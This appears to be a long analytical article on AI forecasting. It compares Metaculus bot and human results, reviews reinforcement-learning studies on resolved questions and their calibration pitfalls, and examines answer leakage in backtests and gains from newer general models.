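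The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, too large to put down to chance. The mix of questions was slightly more favorable to the bots in 2026, with 9 multiple-choice questions instead of 17, but this explains little of the improvement. If the bots had scored the same on each type of question as in 2025, the 2026 mix would have raised their average only from −20.0 to about −18.4. The series has no match for autumn 2025, so it doesn't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better scaffolding, since developers could change both.

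### What a hundred questions can detect

On the spring match's 99 usable questions, the bots trailed the Pros by an average of 1.25 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. If the two teams had been equally accurate, the Pros would have led by at least that much about a quarter of the time (Metaculus reports a one-sided p-value of 0.247).

A match of that size and precision has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points in a two-sided test at the 5% level. A gap that large would mean, for example, that the bots gave about 57% to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 60%. The spring result therefore rules out a deficit near the 20 points of 2025, but the match could easily have missed a difference of a few points. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with the same reliability would take about 1,650 questions. Collecting that many would take more than five years at three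 seasons a year, and both the bots and the Pros would change long before then.

Summer's score of −0.26 is closer to zero than spring's but less precise. Wilson, who runs the comparison at Metaculus, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, well above the spring figure. In summer, the Pros could have been more than 6 points better than the bots or about 6 points worse. Wilson also finds no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784). Weighting the seasons by their precision gives the Pros a lead of about 1 point, with an interval from roughly 4 points in their favour to 2 in the bots'.

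The tournaments have not refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not clearly beat trained people on geopolitical events. They argue, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that people are already close to the limit set by the randomness of such events. The bot team has matched the Pros, a strong human team, but has not finished ahead of them in any of the six matches. Two seasons of scores near zero could mean that the bots have reached that limit or that they are about to pass the Pros.

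### More wins for the Pros, bigger wins for the bots

In spring the Pros did better on about 63 (64%) of the 99 shared questions. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, the chance of the Pros winning that many or more would have been less than 1%. The average score was still close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

A team can win more questions without being more accurate. Suppose the Pros give each of many unlikely events a 3% chance, and the bots give each 6%. Each time an event fails to happen, the Pros gain 100 × ln(0.97/0.94), or about 3 points. Each time one happens, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.06/0.03), or about 69 points. If 4.3% of the events happen, the teams' scores are about equal, although the Pros have won nearly 96% of the questions. The average score is the better measure of accuracy because it includes the size of each win. Still, the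 win count suggests that the teams forecast differently, perhaps because the Pros give likely outcomes higher probabilities.

The gap also depended on the type of question, as Metaculus reports:

| Type of question | Bots' score, second quarter of 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 | Number of questions in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
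| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

The bots' lead on numeric questions would fit de Neufville's argument that research can replace judgment, since someone can forecast Tesla's deliveries fairly well using past deliveries and a sensible range. On binary and multiple-choice questions together, the bots were about 2.8 points behind. But Metaculus advises against giving these differences much weight. It also couldn't calculate a confidence interval for the numeric scores because they were too irregular, and one or two surprises among 21 questions could have reversed the bots' lead.

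### Why teams can tie when individuals do not

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. Nine did in spring 2026 and four did in summer, when bots took four of the top ten places.

In the spring, the ten Pros individually averaged 22.6 Peer points per question and the ten highest-placed bots averaged 17.3, a gap of more than 5 points. The gap between the two teams was only 1.25, so combining forecasts must have helped the bots more than the Pros.

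The likely reason is that the Pros' forecasts are less independent. Under the 2025 rules, they could see each other's numbers and argue about them, so each Pro's forecast already contained some of the team's knowledge. Different developers build the bots, and the bots do not confer, so one bot's mistake has a better chance of being cancelled by another's. Here is an invented example, using the rule for averaging correlated errors:

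| | Error variance of one forecaster | Correlation between errors | Error variance of a team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pros | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Bots | 1.28 | 0.6 | 0.82 |

The average bot is clearly worse than the average Pro in this example, but the two teams are equally accurate.

The claim that nine Pros beat every bot also depends on Metaculus ranking entrants by total score, which gives a bot no points for a question it misses. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions but averaged 23.2 points on them. Ranking by average would have put it fifth, above six of the Pros. Metaculus has good reason to use totals, because a high average on fewer questions is more likely to be luck. The missing answers count against Preseen-Chestnut's reliability, but they are not evidence that it judged the other questions poorly.

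The best bot that answered nearly every question, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5, with an interval from 14.4 to 26.5. That interval overlaps those of all ten Pros, so we can't confidently say that the bot was worse than any particular one of them. Stronger evidence that the Pros were better is that so many of them finished above a field of 173 bots. With that many entrants, luck should have helped some reasonably good bot to the top.

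For someone choosing a forecasting system, the individual results matter more than the team result, because a client who buys one system does not get the combined forecast of ten competing products. Simply adding bots does not help either. Wilson found that the combined forecast of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots and people also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about 50 or 60 questions and a prize pool of $5,000. In summer 2025 the questions covered topics such as the quarrel between Donald Trump and Elon Musk and whether Kemi Badenoch would remain leader of Britain's Conservative Party. Mantic, a British start-up co-founded by a former Google DeepMind researcher, came eighth. According to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025), it earned more than 80% of the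 top human forecasters' average score.

No bot had reached the top ten before, and the best bot of the previous season had come 25th. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers Are Beating Humans at Predicting Future Outcomes* (2025) reports that Wilson urged caution at the time because the contest had only 60 questions and most entrants were amateurs. Mantic then came fourth in the autumn Cup, and Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026, behind two people.

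Most entrants answer only some of the questions, so headlines about bots beating 99% of human competitors make these results sound more impressive than they are. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus also ranks its own simple bots among the much smaller group of forecasters who answered more than 75% of the questions. In summer 2025, its best simple bot came 37th both in the whole field and in this group, so everybody above it, including Mantic, had answered more than 75% of the questions. The same reasoning applies to the next two Cups.

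| Cup | Highest-placed bot | All entrants | Entrants who answered more than 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | About 550 | 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 1,130 | 54 |

Third out of 54 committed forecasters is still an excellent result. But Metaculus's simple bot came 33rd in that spring Cup, which put it in the top 3% of all entrants. It finished ahead of more than a thousand people, largely because it answered more of the questions, and ranked in the bottom half of the committed forecasters.

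The Cup is also a weaker test of independent judgment than the match against the Pros. Metaculus shows participants the crowd's forecast on its main site, so entrants can borrow from it. The standard Peer score also covers the whole time a question is open, while the bot tournaments score only the forecast standing when the question closes. Scoring the whole period favors anyone who updates promptly, and a bot can update every question every day without getting tired. Prompt updating is a real forecasting skill, but it depends as much on stamina as on judgment.

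Luck also plays a large part. When Astral Codex Ten checked the summer 2026 Cup standings in July, only two of the people who had made the top ten in spring were there again, along with two bots. Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win.

By 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the human forecaster Ben Shindel by 660.6 points to 620.6, and de Neufville counted five bots in the top ten. A single question can produce a gap of about that size. If laertes had given 60% throughout to something that happened and Shindel had given it 90%, Shindel would have outscored laertes by about 40 points on that question. De Neufville compares these contests to exhibition matches.

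Questions were still open at that point, so the August standings do not establish who won. Alexander's November article also cites the Cup but gives no final standings. Even a win for laertes would add only modestly to the evidence, because several strong bots had entered and any of them could have had a lucky season. Having five bots near the top is better evidence of parity than who was leading. The next Cup opened on 28 August and, according to Metaculus, runs until 1 January 2027.

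Bots may be stronger in finance than in other areas. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, another Metaculus tournament, which covers finance. Alexander's best guess in July was that bots were very slightly better than the best people in finance and very slightly worse at everything else. The spring results on numeric questions are consistent with this, though neither they nor the Market Pulse result is strong evidence alone.

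### Experts on American democracy

Pro forecasters are generalists, and someone worried about a particular country's politics might prefer to ask people who study it. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of the Metaculus crowd and, for six events, those of surveyed experts. It shows the experts' median forecasts both as given and after a correction for pessimism.

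The comparison gives forecasts and reasons but no accuracy scores, so it can't yet show whether the systems or the experts did better. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, the experts had until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. Fair scoring would have to allow for the up to eight weeks of extra news available for the later forecasts. Six events are also far too few to separate forecasters of similar skill.

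## Training and testing on questions that have already resolved

Live forecasts take weeks or months to score. Developers can avoid the wait by asking a model about events that happened after its training data ends. For example, Alibaba released its Qwen3 language models in April 2025, so their training data could not cover Ukraine's appointment of Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister that July. A developer can give one of these models news from before mid-June, ask who will become prime minister, and grade the answer immediately.

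A developer who only records the grades on a model's forecasts is running a backtest, while one who also uses them to adjust the model is doing reinforcement learning on outcomes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, train on past events because waiting for new ones is "too slow as a feedback loop".

*Future-as-Label* uses two models. The predictor, which is the model being trained, is given only material published before the forecast date. The resolver uses later news to determine what happened. It is never given the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the training but don't systematically favour any style of forecasting.

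### One training step

Suppose the predictor makes four attempts at a question, answers 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. The Brier penalties are 0.64, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, and they average 0.265. An attempt's advantage is the average penalty minus its own penalty, so the advantages are −0.375, 0.015, 0.105 and 0.255. Training then makes the reasoning behind the last three attempts more likely, especially the reasoning that led to 0.9, and the reasoning behind the first less likely.

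If the true chance was 60%, this step pushed the model in the wrong direction, because 0.9 was an overconfident forecast that got lucky. On similar questions where the event does not happen, the advantages change:

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average when the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.375 | +0.325 | −0.095 |
| 0.5 | +0.015 | +0.115 | +0.055 |
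| 0.6 | +0.105 | +0.005 | +0.065 |
| 0.9 | +0.255 | −0.445 | −0.025 |

Over many such questions, the honest forecast gains the most and a forecast of 0.9 loses slightly. Any single outcome can push training in the wrong direction, but many outcomes together will favour honest probabilities because the Brier score is strictly proper.

### Why a common adjustment spoils the probabilities

The usual form of this training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In forecasting, this discards information about how bad a mistake was.

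As a simple example of the effect, suppose that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two attempts at forecasting it give probabilities of 80% and 90%.

| Advantage of the 90% forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dividing | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
| After dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Before the division, the 90% forecast usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot, so on average training discourages it. After the division, every win and every loss counts the same, so training strongly encourages this overconfident forecast because it wins four times in five.

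Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *AlphaBet*. Let q be the true probability of an outcome, and σ the standard deviation of the scores that the model's attempts would receive if that outcome occurred. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation pulls the model's forecasts towards q/σ, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. If the true probability is 80% and the model's attempts are split evenly between 80% and 90%, the forecasts are pulled towards about 96%. The target moves as the attempts change, and some spreads make it too cautious instead of too bold. Subtracting the average without dividing keeps the target at q.

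In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already found that GRPO made models highly overconfident about chance events, while two methods without the division produced well-calibrated models. Turtel and colleagues found the same pattern in forecasting: 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. When the question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, the overconfident version's response described this as extremely unlikely and gave a probability of exactly zero.

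In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made the probability scores steadily worse, but the model stayed about as good at picking the most likely outcome. A developer who tracked only the share of correct answers would not have noticed that the probabilities were getting worse.

### Whether chance outcomes can teach

Even with the right formula, outcomes are a noisy guide. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured the effect of this noise using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained one copy of a small model on the real answers. For a second copy, Levy randomly replaced each answer with either 100 or 0, so that an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100. A third copy was rewarded only for the format of its answers.

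After 512 examples, the copy trained with real answers scored about 0.75 for correctness, and the copy trained with random draws scored about 0.65. The copy that had learned only the format scored 0.675, so the noisy rewards were on average worse than none. When Levy trained models on real resolved questions, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

Levy concluded that outcomes were too noisy for training on this scale and instead used the market prices of 512 popular Polymarket questions as the correct answers. This worked better, and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) ended up closer to the market than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But closeness to the market measures agreement with traders, and a model that learns to imitate them is limited by their accuracy. Levy later found that training on prices transferred poorly to other kinds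 of questions, perhaps because models learned to look for other people's forecasts online.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping the division by the standard deviation and said it weakened the thesis's results on outcomes. The collapse to 50% may therefore have come more from the training method and the small models than from forecasting itself. Levy and others have since trained successfully on outcomes.

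### What the trained forecasters achieved

Turtel and colleagues gave their models a question and some earlier news, as did *Future-as-Label*. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting start-up Mantic trained a model to forecast from research that other AI agents had collected. Ye and colleagues had the model search for itself during training. All the scores below come from backtests, and each row uses different questions.

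| Work | Size of trained model | Training questions | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market price: 0.151 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 | A 235-billion-parameter sibling: 0.211 |
| Thinking Machines (higher is better) | 120 billion | About 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: slightly lower |
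| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028, most of them on several dates | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

Three of the rows show Brier scores. Ye and colleagues' scores are much higher because many of their questions have several possible answers, and the Brier score adds up the errors on all of them. Mantic uses a rescaled logarithmic score, on which always predicting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

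Small trained models can match much larger untrained ones, but they have not matched the market where the comparison exists. Turtel and colleagues' model closed about two-fifths of the gap between its starting point and Polymarket, partly by combining seven forecasts per question. The model from *AlphaBet* gave the correct answer, on a geometric average, about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd gave it. The large gain in *Future-as-Label* started from a very low base, since the starting score of 0.247 is barely better than answering 50% every time.

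Training at scale also caused failures. Without safeguards, Turtel and colleagues' model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched into Chinese halfway through a sentence about the American football player Patrick Mahomes. The researchers penalized such output, as well as forecasts without an explanation.

### Where the practice questions come from

Prediction markets have too few questions to train models at the scale developers want, and most of the questions are binary. A model can get a binary question right half the time with bad reasoning, and training then reinforces that reasoning. Chandak and colleagues therefore had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into questions whose answer is a name or a place, such as the one about Ukraine's prime minister. They discarded more than 90% of the candidate questions and kept about 52,000.

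Open-ended questions need a different reward. An adapted Brier score gives a correct answer 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², where q is the model's stated confidence. A model that states 5% confidence in an answer with a 5% chance of being right receives an average reward of only 0.0025, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. Trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added a full point for a correct answer, which raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

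OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, beat the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on this Brier score in a test on 302 later questions, and its calibration improved even on tests unrelated to forecasting. But training only on open-ended questions did not improve its forecasts on binary questions from Metaculus, so the final version was trained on both kinds.

### Letting the model search the past

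A model that trains on fixed news summaries cannot learn to find what the summaries leave out. Levy's models of three sizes all levelled off at about the same score, and they repeated the summaries' errors. One summary wrongly implied that a market on whether the Israel–Iran ceasefire would break by 11 July 2025 had resolved Yes. A trained model answered 100%, while the market probability was 0.6%.

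Training helped Mantic's model more when it had the collected research and special tools for describing when an event might happen. It gained about 7 points with them and only 3 without them.

A model that searches today's internet during training can find the answers, so Levy's later work replaced it with a simulated internet of the past. Search results come from old versions of Wikipedia articles and an archive of dated news articles. When the model opens a web page, it gets a copy that the Internet Archive saved before the forecast date. Financial data and Google search trends also stop at that date.

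For this system, the developer went back to training on real outcomes, using the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.1, and reported much larger gains. It backtested the model on 100 questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, and nearly all the training questions had resolved before the test questions opened. One version also entered live Metaculus contests in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, which is modest evidence that the skill holds up on the live internet. The developer says the model still falls short of the best forecasting systems.

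*AlphaBet* uses a similar archive and has the model forecast each event as of several dates before it was settled, usually about four. This gives developers more training examples from each outcome. Training on several dates instead of one helped most with early forecasts, improving the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before settlement and by 0.017 for those made within three days of it.

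Ye and colleagues also separated better searching from better judgment. They collected the articles that the model had found before and after training, then gave both sets to models that could not search:

| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

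The articles found after training produced a gain of about 0.015. Having the trained model read the same articles produced a gain of about 0.06, four times as large. More than half of that second gain remained without any articles, so the model had probably learned better starting assumptions, or simply more caution. The rest, a little over 0.02, is the best evidence in these studies that training on outcomes improves how a model weighs what it reads.

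Training a model without search can make it search less. After Ye and colleagues trained their own base model with OpenForecaster's method, the model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. Its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their main benchmark but improved on a second one.

### How later information gets in

All these results depend on keeping the model from learning what happened after the forecast date, which is harder than it sounds. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares a backtest to questions from a time traveller. If somebody from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040.

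Suppose somebody had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a 2025 test of resolved questions can work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a test set by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a set by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason.

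Questions written from news reports can also reveal their answers, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of their selected questions contained the answer outright. Training on the uncleaned questions made their model worse at forecasting, presumably because it learned to look for clues to the answer.

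Search engines are another source of leaks. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting results to January through September 2024, and got a page that mentioned its Nobel Prize, which the committee announced that October. Publishers update old pages without changing the date. Search rankings can also reveal later events, even when every page is old. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned results about American politics, a link that few people would have made before the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

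A model may know about events after its stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that it could have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore what it knows fails because models cannot reliably tell when they could first have known something.

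Training adds a further problem, because each outcome gives the model information about the period it is forecasting. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, in date order, and tested it only on forecasts made after the last training question had resolved. Mantic was less strict, training on questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and testing on questions from the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but a training question about whether a minister was still in office in December 2025 could help it answer one about a resignation that June. The untrained models in the comparison did not have this advantage, so Mantic's narrow lead over them is doubtful, though the overlap may not explain all of the 7-point gain.

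*Future-as-Label* has a similar but smaller weakness. It tests a Qwen3 model on forecasts from February 2025 onwards. Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official training cutoff, and they start their own test in May, after Qwen3's release. The untrained model scored close to a coin flip, which suggests that it did not know many answers.

Better backtests are possible. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines an archive of about 20 million news pages with live web search. An AI reviewer checks every web page for information from after the forecast date. It sees neither the question nor the answer, so it cannot hide a page just because the page predicted the outcome correctly. In runs that used only web search, the reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more effort, it found later information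 in 14 that it had first let through.

### The AIA Forecaster's claim of parity

The investment firm Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* is the best-known case where leakage matters. Its system scored 0.1076 on 498 ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, better than the superforecasters' 0.1110. About seven leaked answers could account for that lead if each moved a forecast from 50% to 0% or 100%, whichever was correct.

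Bridgewater's researchers explain that a harmless search such as "Google stock price analysis" can return an article that reveals whether Alphabet's shares reached $190. They had a language model check the search results for later information, audited 502 of its decisions by hand, and estimated that 1.65% of all results contained such information. In a simplified version of the system, removing every flagged response raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and assuming a forecast of 50% wherever there were at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. Neither change is large enough to cancel a lead of 0.0034.

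These checks are reassuring about the leaks the language model caught, but it missed nine of 25 in the audit. A leak rate of 1.65% per search result can also affect many questions, because the system makes ten separate forecasts and each can run several searches. If a question drew on 50 results and leaks were spread evenly, the chance of at least one leak would be 56%. Many leaks would not change the forecast, but nobody can tell how many did.

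The researchers also ran the system live, where leakage is impossible. It scored 0.1002 on 64 questions and the market scored 0.1111, but that is too few questions to tell which was more accurate, and no superforecasters took part. The backtest is good evidence that the system was close to superforecasters in 2025, but weak evidence that it had matched them. The live results from ForecastBench in 2026 are a better basis for that claim.

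### Between checkable and uncheckable tasks

Forecasts are slow to check in use, but they can be checked quickly in training if the questions have already resolved. A model that forecasts well after such training therefore does not refute the claim that models falter where answers cannot be checked during training. If anything, people who believe the claim would expect a trained model to outperform an untrained model from the same family that is seven times its size.

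The results do count against a stricter version, in which the reward must be clean as well as quick. Models learned from outcomes even though an outcome shows only whether an event happened, not whether 60% was the right probability.

Levy places forecasting in "a gray zone of verifiability", more general than mathematics and code but still eventually checkable. *Future-as-Label* places it closer to mathematics, treating it as an extension of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in which the answer arrives after a delay. Paleka and colleagues are more doubtful that the check is sound in training. They argue that a model can improve by memorising events from the period, and that putting the questions in date order teaches it to forecast only a short way ahead. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order, so the order may matter less than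 Paleka and colleagues feared, though this does not rule out memorisation.

*Future-as-Label* seems right about short-term questions with clear public answers. Long-term questions are different, because practice questions have to resolve between the model's cutoff and the present. A model whose training data ended a year ago can practise forecasts up to a year ahead, but not ten-year forecasts. Each new model also has a later cutoff, so practice questions that resolved before that date can no longer be used.

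Other questions can never be fully answered. Levy's later training included questions about personal decisions, of the form "If I do X, will I regret it?" Someone who does X can eventually say whether they regret it, but not how the alternative would have turned out.

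## Whether general models improved without being trained to forecast

General models that practised mainly on mathematics and code can test the claim about uncheckable answers, unlike models trained directly on past questions. As far as outsiders can tell, most of the models behind the leading forecasting systems are of this kind, and their forecasts have improved a good deal since 2023. It is hard to explain why, because each new model differs from its predecessor in several ways at once.

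### One prompt, many models

The cleanest comparisons change the language model and leave the rest of the system alone. In spring 2026 Metaculus ranked 65 of its own simple bots against one another, nearly all with the same prompt and most with the same news search. A score of 0 is the average of the 65. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average Peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 11.32 | 7.18 to 15.45 |
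| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 8.94 | 6.35 to 11.53 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.62 | 5.12 to 12.11 |
| o3 | 8.46 | 5.18 to 11.74 |
| GPT-4.1, with a revised prompt | 6.84 | 3.10 to 10.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 | 3.68 to 9.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.23 | −0.29 to 6.76 |

GPT-5.1's score means it put roughly 12% more probability on what happened than the other bots did, on a geometric average. Its lead over the next three models, including its successor, GPT-5.2, could be due to chance. The evidence for a gap between the top and bottom rows is stronger, because their intervals don't overlap. Both bots used the same prompt and news service, so the difference almost certainly comes from the model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 ten months later.

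A shared prompt may still suit some models better than others. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models forecast worse with a narrative prompt, even with the same news articles. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that better prompting alone could not raise a weaker model to the level of a leading one, and that the choice of model was the biggest difference between bots in the first four tournaments.

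Metaculus also keeps a running leaderboard, on which models answer most of the site's open questions with a simple fixed prompt. It sets GPT-4o's score at 0. In June 2026, Metaculus listed these scores among others:

| Forecaster | Model released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | November 2025 | 16.1 |
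| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | November 2025 | 19.5 |
| Metaculus community | – | 22.4 |
| Pro forecasters | – | 36.0 |

In eighteen months, general models closed a little over half the gap between GPT-4o and the Pros. Progress was uneven, with almost none between o3 and GPT-5. The order of the models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 leads here but is missing from the top twelve in the spring ranking, even though Metaculus ran it that season.

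At the trend of 0.9 points a month, gaining the remaining 16 points would take about a year and a half, and Metaculus projects that simple bots will pass the Pros around June 2027. Alexander expects faster progress from general models. In November 2026 he estimated that ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised systems and predicted that they would match top humans by the end of the year. His prediction can't be checked against the June scores because they don't include the newest models.

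ForecastBench also shows improvement. Bastani and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. GPT-4's score was 48% lower than 0.25, GPT-4.5's was 60% lower, and the superforecasters' was 68% lower. Both models had basic prompts and no news, so scaffolding can't explain the gain.

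Market prices can explain part of the improvement of 0.016 a year, however, because the models behind that trend mostly saw them. Models that did not see prices improved by 0.036 a year on market questions, which is better evidence. But that improvement started from weak performance, since ForecastBench's own models without prices barely did better than always answering 50%.

A later comparison is less useful because more than the model changed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an improvement from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for an early Grok 4.20 a year later, but xAI's Grok entry could search the web and averaged eight forecasts.

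### What reasoning adds

In 2025 de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He dropped that objection once they solved important open problems in mathematics. Simultaneous progress in mathematics and forecasting doesn't show that one caused the other, though the inference is natural.

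The closest thing to a direct test is to vary how long a model reasons. Developers taught models to reason at length largely by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code, so if longer reasoning also improves forecasts, some of what the models learned has carried over to forecasting. In all eight of Metaculus's pairs of bots, the version that reasoned more won. The pairs covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Both bots in a pair used the same underlying model, so a larger pretraining run or more recent knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference.

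On the running leaderboard, high reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 2.9 points, GPT-5.1's by 2.3 and o3's by 0.9. GPT-5 scored 13.6 with it and 13.7 without. The eight wins are good evidence that more reasoning usually helps, but the benefit varies a lot between models.

Reasoning models also did well among the simple bots in earlier tournaments. Metaculus lists o1-preview in sixth place in late 2024, and also lists a first place for o1 and a second for o3. But GPT-4.1, which OpenAI built without long reasoning, came seventh in the spring ranking, ahead of o4-mini with high reasoning. Its revised prompt probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-4.1 had done worse with a revised prompt than with the standard one in the autumn. The model's interval is wide, but a model can evidently forecast fairly well without being trained for long reasoning.

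*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* examines how reasoning affects predictions of which research idea will win. Qwen3 gained about 5 percentage points from thinking before it answered, and GPT-5 improved with each increase in its thinking budget, though by less each time. Llama 3.1 got worse when prompted to reason, falling from 30.0% to 27.4%. This may suggest that reasoning helps only after a model has been trained to reason.

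On a second set of questions, though, Llama's score rose from 12.8% to 36.3% when it reasoned. All these Llama scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two ideas, so they must partly measure something else, perhaps whether the model gave a usable answer. They are weak evidence about carry-over in either direction.

There is also evidence that reasoning helps models pick the right answer without helping them judge how confident to be. *System1-Arena* (2026) tested four open models with reasoning budgets of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Larger budgets made all four more accurate across 13 subjects, but sometimes made their Brier scores worse. This may be because, in mathematics training, a correct answer usually gets the same reward whether the model was 60% or 99% confident, so the model can learn to answer correctly more often without learning to give accurate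 probabilities.

Forecasting was the hardest subject for 25 of the 29 models that *System1-Arena* compared, and no model got more than 61.6% of the forecasts right. These results fit the weak version of the claim but may not support it much. Some events are unpredictable for everybody, so the low scores may reflect the questions as much as the models.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) challenges this more directly, arguing that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. It concerns time series forecasting, where the task is to extend a run of numbers, which differs from weighing news about a court case. Still, it is a reason not to assume that general ability improves every kind of forecast.

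### Pretraining as practice at forecasting

Reasoning may account for less of the improvement than pretraining does. During pretraining, a model reads a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next word, and receives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the actual next word. This is Metaculus's logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so a model does best by giving its actual estimates. On this view, a language model has made trillions of scored forecasts by the end of pretraining.

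Suppose a news report begins "The central bank left its main interest rate", and the model gives 80% to "unchanged" and 5% to "at". If the next word is "unchanged", the penalty is 0.22. If it is "at", as in "at 4%", the penalty is 3.00. The bank did the same thing in both cases, so the larger penalty is for misjudging the journalist's phrasing. Most of the model's practice in pretraining is of this kind.

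Two other differences weaken the analogy:

- *Order.* Models don't normally read their training data in date order. One may read about the result of an election before it reads the previews, and then it can fill in the winner from memory.
- *Subject.* The model learns to predict what people write. If a rumour was false but widely repeated, repeating it is the right answer.

GPT-4.5 is the main evidence that pretraining improves forecasting, because OpenAI built it chiefly by scaling up pretraining and it does not reason at length before answering. It was clearly better than GPT-4 on ForecastBench, but it copied market prices on half of the benchmark. On dataset questions, which have no market price to copy, the best model in the same comparison was o3, a reasoning model. Neither pretraining nor reasoning training seems to explain all of the improvement.

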